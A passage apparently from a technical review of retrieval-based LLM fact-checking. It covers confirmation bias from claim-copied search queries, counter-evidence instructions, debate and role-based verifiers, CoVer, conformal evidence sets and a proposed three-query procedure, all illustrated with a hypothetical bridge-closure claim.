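| Qwen3-Next | +9.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 | −8.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +30.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +0.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When Sol was told to search for evidence against its hypothesis, it found and opened counter-evidence about as often as it had without a hypothesis, and it regained 40.0 of the 42.0 points it had lost. Luna recovered in the same way, but less fully.

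Telling these two models to read both sides helped them about half as much as telling them to search against the hypothesis. The instruction to read both sides covers only candidates the model has already seen, so a model whose first search returns only Maren Corvane can follow it without searching again. It also barely helped Qwen3-Next, which is surprising because Qwen's main fault had been not opening counter-evidence. The instruction to search against the hypothesis did much more to get Qwen to open it.

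The last three models show that finding more counter-evidence isn't enough, and isn't always necessary. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening almost exactly the same share of counter-evidence as before, so the instruction must have changed something else, probably how the model weighed what it read. The gain was also larger than the 21.2 points GLM-5 had lost because of the wrong guess. The model had declined to choose an answer in 22% of trials with the wrong guess, so part of the gain could come from answering more often.

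With the instruction, MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. The 95% interval for the loss is 4.1 to 16.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. MiniMax had often given the planted answer even after opening counter-evidence, so opening more was unlikely to help much, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell. One possibility, which Xiao and Yu did not test, is that the instruction applies to whichever answer the model currently favors. If MiniMax had already moved to the right answer, the instruction would then have required it to look for evidence against that answer.

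Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. They chose six models, and the instructions may have changed the queries, the choice of documents and the reasoning all at once. An auditor should therefore try such an instruction on the model they are auditing and measure its effect on the verdicts as well as the evidence.

### Keeping the two sides apart

Many systems in which models debate a claim leave the search queries unchanged. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents *DebateCV*, in which one model argues for the claim, another argues against it, and a third moderates, deciding after each round whether to continue and giving the verdict at the end. Both debaters receive the same evidence, so if a query copied from the claim didn't retrieve the inspection report on the Harlow Bridge, the model arguing against the claim can't cite it.

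He and colleagues tested the system on the 500 AVERITEC development claims, using evidence retrieved by HerO's method. With a moderator trained on debates, it was 72.0% accurate, compared with 70.2% for a single model trained in the ordinary way. With human-collected evidence, the figures were 83.4% and 80.4%. But the trained debate system also reached 65.0% with no evidence, and answering *refuted* every time would have scored 61.0%. Much of the system's accuracy therefore doesn't come from arguing over documents.

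Without training, debate scored 57.4% and a single GPT-4o scored 52.2%, but a version in which two models cooperated scored 57.0%. Having the models argue against each other therefore seems to have added little to the benefit of using more than one. Debate also cost about 2.1 cents per claim, compared with 0.6 cents for the single model.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* makes a stricter comparison by testing the roles against another way of using the same amount of computation. An *advocate* proposes findings with quotations from the evidence, and a *challenger* separately looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An *auditor* then judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which role proposed it or which side it was meant to help, and the program derives a verdict from the findings that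 remain. The set of passages is fixed, so again only the way they are read changes.

The table shows the results for 300 claims with the same 9-billion-parameter model in every role.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Model calls per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 1.1 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five judgements | 196 | 5.5 | 18,678 |
| Advocate, challenger and auditor | 164 | 3.7 | 17,244 |
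| One judge, overruled when the roles reach a verdict | 195 | 4.8 | about 21,000 |

The roles did badly alone because they gave no verdict on 132 claims. The verdicts they did reach were correct 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge's. Letting the roles overrule the judge gained 9 claims, but asking the judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, gained 10.

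An earlier version of the same system could also search for more pages, so its roles could change the evidence. It gave 47 correct verdicts on one set of 100 claims, compared with 50 for the single judge, and 36 on another set, compared with 39, while using 12 to 13 times as many model calls. On the first set, the researchers also gave the single judge one further search and a second verdict, but this didn't correct any wrong verdicts or reverse any correct ones. The model was small and judged claims poorly, so better models might benefit more from an extra search.

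Another design searches separately for supporting and refuting evidence, which changes what reaches the model. He and colleagues describe one example, a fake-news detector by Bo Wang and colleagues (2024). If a report lists supporting and refuting papers in two columns but draws both from a single query, the layout changes only how the evidence is read.

### Checking that a page does more than repeat the claim

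The rumour about the Harlow Bridge contains the claim and nothing to back it up. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, describe a verifier designed to discount such pages. A model labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant and scores it from 0 to 1 on four qualities:

- whether it addresses the central point of the claim
- whether it concerns the same people, time, place and numbers
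- whether its source seems reliable
- whether it contains facts of its own, instead of repeating a rumour or a headline

The average of the four is the item's weight. CoVer adds up the weights on each side and checks whether the best evidence on the heavier side settles the claim. If the answer is *supported*, it also checks for and rejects evidence that only quotes a claim or rumour, or that concerns a different person or date.

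This last check changes only how the evidence is read, and its value varied widely between datasets. Removing it lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 68.5% in a task about choosing the best of several conflicting notes on a social media post. On FEVER, a large set of claims based on Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 88.5%, and on a set of questions with conflicting answers it didn't change. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pages were rejected for merely repeating a claim rather than for another reason. They gave every method the same evidence in these tests. In a small additional test with retrieval, CoVer scored 69.6 on macro-F1 and the best competing method scored 59.2.

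### A guarantee that starts after the search

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that sorts retrieved passages into a supporting set and a refuting set, with a statistical guarantee for each. A passage can be in both sets or neither. One example is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, and another version gives 40,627, which refutes it.

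The method needs a collection of claims whose supporting and refuting passages people have already labelled. For the refuting side, it works like this:

1. A model scores how strongly each passage contradicts its claim.
2. For every labelled claim, the method notes the score of the strongest passage that truly refutes it.
3. It sets a threshold low enough to let through about 90% of those passages.
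4. For a new claim, every retrieved passage above the threshold goes into the refuting set.

If the new claim and its passages resemble the labelled ones, then:

P(the set contains a truly refuting passage, given that the search found one) ≥ 0.9

On 2,000 claims from the dataset used for calibration, the refuting sets met this condition 92.9% of the time and the supporting sets 92.1%. The trade-off was that, on average, fewer than half of the passages in a supporting set actually supported the claim. On FEVER, even with a threshold calibrated on FEVER claims, the rates fell to 81.5% and 83.3%, below the 90% target.

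The condition "given that the search found one" matters most here. Suppose a copied query finds a sound refutation for 40% of false claims. The method will then show a refutation for about 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of them. If adding an opposing query raises the share found to 80%, the share shown rises to 72%. Adjusting the threshold could not achieve this, because the missing pages were never candidates. The designer would also have to recalibrate after adding the query, since the retrieved passages would no longer resemble those used to set the threshold.

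In a small live test, Jenkins and Cardei had a model answer 60 questions using retrieved passages and split the answers into 194 claims. The search found no evidence for or against 142 of these claims, so the system should have abstained, but it gave a verdict on every one. Most of the 194 claims were odd statements about information missing from the passages, so the rate may differ for ordinary claims. Still, a guarantee about the evidence clearly doesn't ensure a sound verdict.

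### The reverse bias

A query that looks for evidence against a claim is also loaded, and it can make a true claim look doubtful. Suppose the chatbot had correctly written that corroded cables closed the Harlow Bridge. A natural way to look for evidence against this is to search for a rival cause, with "Harlow Bridge closed 2024 faulty steel". This is the same query as the one copied from the false claim, and it puts the rumour at the top of the results.

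The harm from opposing queries depends on the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose each page from a neutral query has a 10% chance of contradicting a true claim, and each page from an opposing query has a 40% chance. With three independent pages, the chance that at least one contradicts the claim is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, for the neutral query and 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, for the opposing query. With the opposing query, an evaluator that labels a claim *conflicting* whenever it finds evidence on both sides, as the AVERITEC baseline does, would fail to label most true claims as supported.

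A verifier that takes the query into account would give each denial less weight. If the opposing query returns denials 80% of the time when the claim is false and 40% of the time when it is true, each denial should only halve the odds that the claim is true (0.4/0.8).

None of the studies discussed here tests the objection directly. Xiao and Yu gave their instructions only to models that had received a wrong guess, where looking for counter-evidence leads towards the truth. A direct test would give the same instructions after a correct guess. The result for Sonnet 4.6 hints at what such a test might find, because the wrong guess had not affected this model and it therefore had little to gain from the instructions. When it was told to search against its hypothesis, its accuracy changed by −1.0 point (interval −3.0 to +0.9), so any harm to this model was small. MiniMax may be an example of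 the opposite.

Bakke and Heggelund's slanted articles are a closer test, since their 500 claims included true ones. Articles written to refute the claim didn't reduce the number of *supported* verdicts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the slant changed the evidence less than it seemed to.

There is better evidence that *reading* methods can lean too far towards rejection. He and colleagues found that an untrained moderator wrongly answered *conflicting* in 26.2% of the cases where it could have made that mistake, compared with 12.6% for a single model. A debater whose job is to oppose the claim will find something to say even when the claim is true. In one example, the claim correctly stated that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The opposing debater argued that "confirmed" could refer to 27 October, the day she took up her duties.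 The moderator rejected this argument. After training, the moderator's rate of wrongly answering *conflicting* fell to 1.5%.

CoVer leans the same way by design. It allows only two verdicts, treats insufficient evidence as *refuted* and gives ties to *refuted*. Its final check also applies only to support, so a page that merely repeats a denial doesn't face it. On a set of social media posts with conflicting notes, 81.5% of which counted as refuted, CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, but its balanced accuracy was only 64.5%. If r is the share of refuted posts it got right and s the share of supported ones, then:

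0.815r + 0.185s = 0.860 and (r + s)/2 = 0.645

Solving these gives r ≈ 0.99 and s ≈ 0.30, so CoVer rejected nearly every post it should have rejected, but also about 70% of those it should have accepted. The same calculation for Confact, a competing method that uses information about the reliability of sources, gives r ≈ 0.87 and s ≈ 0.65. Confact's overall accuracy was slightly lower, but it would be much better for checking claims when most of them are true.

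Suppose that adding an opposing query corrects the verdict on 30% of false claims but turns a correct verdict into a wrong one on 5% of true claims. The query then increases the number of correct verdicts only if less than about 86% of the claims are true (0.30/(0.30 + 0.05)). Someone who cares more about catching errors than about avoiding false alarms might use the query even above that threshold, but should measure both rates first.

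### A combined search for the Harlow Bridge

The following procedure combines these findings to check the claim that faulty steel closed the bridge. No study has tested it as a whole. It takes the top two results from each of three queries, using the three-page collection and BM25 scores from the earlier example.

| Query | Type | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause | Neutral | Inspection report (0.84), fact-check (0.40) |
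| Harlow Bridge closed 2024 faulty steel | Copied | Rumour (0.98), fact-check (0.82) |
| Harlow Bridge closure corroded cables | Opposing | Inspection report (0.78), fact-check (0.78) |

The evaluator runs the neutral query first because its results supply the rival cause to name in the opposing query. In keyword search, naming a rival cause works better than adding a word like "debunked". The query "Harlow Bridge faulty steel debunked" ranks the pages in the same order as the copied query (rumour 0.71, fact-check 0.55, report 0.12) because none of them contains "debunked". If the neutral query turns up no rival cause, the evaluator has to add a word like "debunked" instead, which may work better in a search engine that uses meaning as well as words.

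**Merging the results**

1. Take the same number of results from each query, remove duplicates and treat pages that copy one another as a single source.
2. Ask of every page, whichever side it is on, what grounds it gives. Set aside pages that only assert the claim or only deny it, but follow any source they cite.
3. Compare the remaining pages by the quality of their grounds. Don't count them, because the number on each side depends on which queries the evaluator sent.

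In the bridge example, this approach excludes the rumour, which gives no grounds, and the fact-check, which in the shortened form used here denies the claim without citing anything. That leaves the inspection report, which identifies the cables as the cause, so the verdict is *refuted*.

Applying the same standard to both sides is the main protection against reverse bias. If the claim had been that corroded cables closed the bridge, the copied and opposing queries would have swapped places and returned the same three pages. The rumour would again have been excluded, and the report would have rated the claim *supported*. Under the AVERITEC baseline's rule, the rumour alone would have made that true claim *conflicting*.

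**Stopping**

1. Run all three queries before giving any verdict, even if the first results seem to settle the matter. An evaluator that searches again only when it is about to reject a claim, or only when it is about to accept one, builds in a bias.
2. Stop if the pages that remain after merging agree and settle the claim.
3. If they disagree, or none remains, send up to two more neutral queries on the unresolved point, such as "Harlow Bridge steel inspection". If that doesn't resolve it, answer *conflicting* when there are good grounds on both sides and *not enough evidence* otherwise.

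An opposing query that finds nothing weakly supports the claim, and the support is weaker for obscure subjects. Suppose that such a query would find a sound refutation for 60% of false claims about a famous bridge, and something that looks like one for 5% of true claims. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. For an obscure bridge, where the query would find a refutation for only 10% of false claims, the factor is 0.95/0.90, or only about 1.06.

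**Cost**

The procedure takes three to five searches per claim, while the simplest evaluators use one. An answer with 100 claims would therefore take 300 to 500 searches. OpenAI's procedure allows up to 300 for the same answer, and SAFE makes 500 by default, so for evaluators like these the procedure would mostly change the content of the queries. The neutral and copied queries can run at the same time, but the opposing query has to wait for the neutral results. The model also has up to six pages to read per claim before any follow-up searches, although the six results in this example contain only three different pages.
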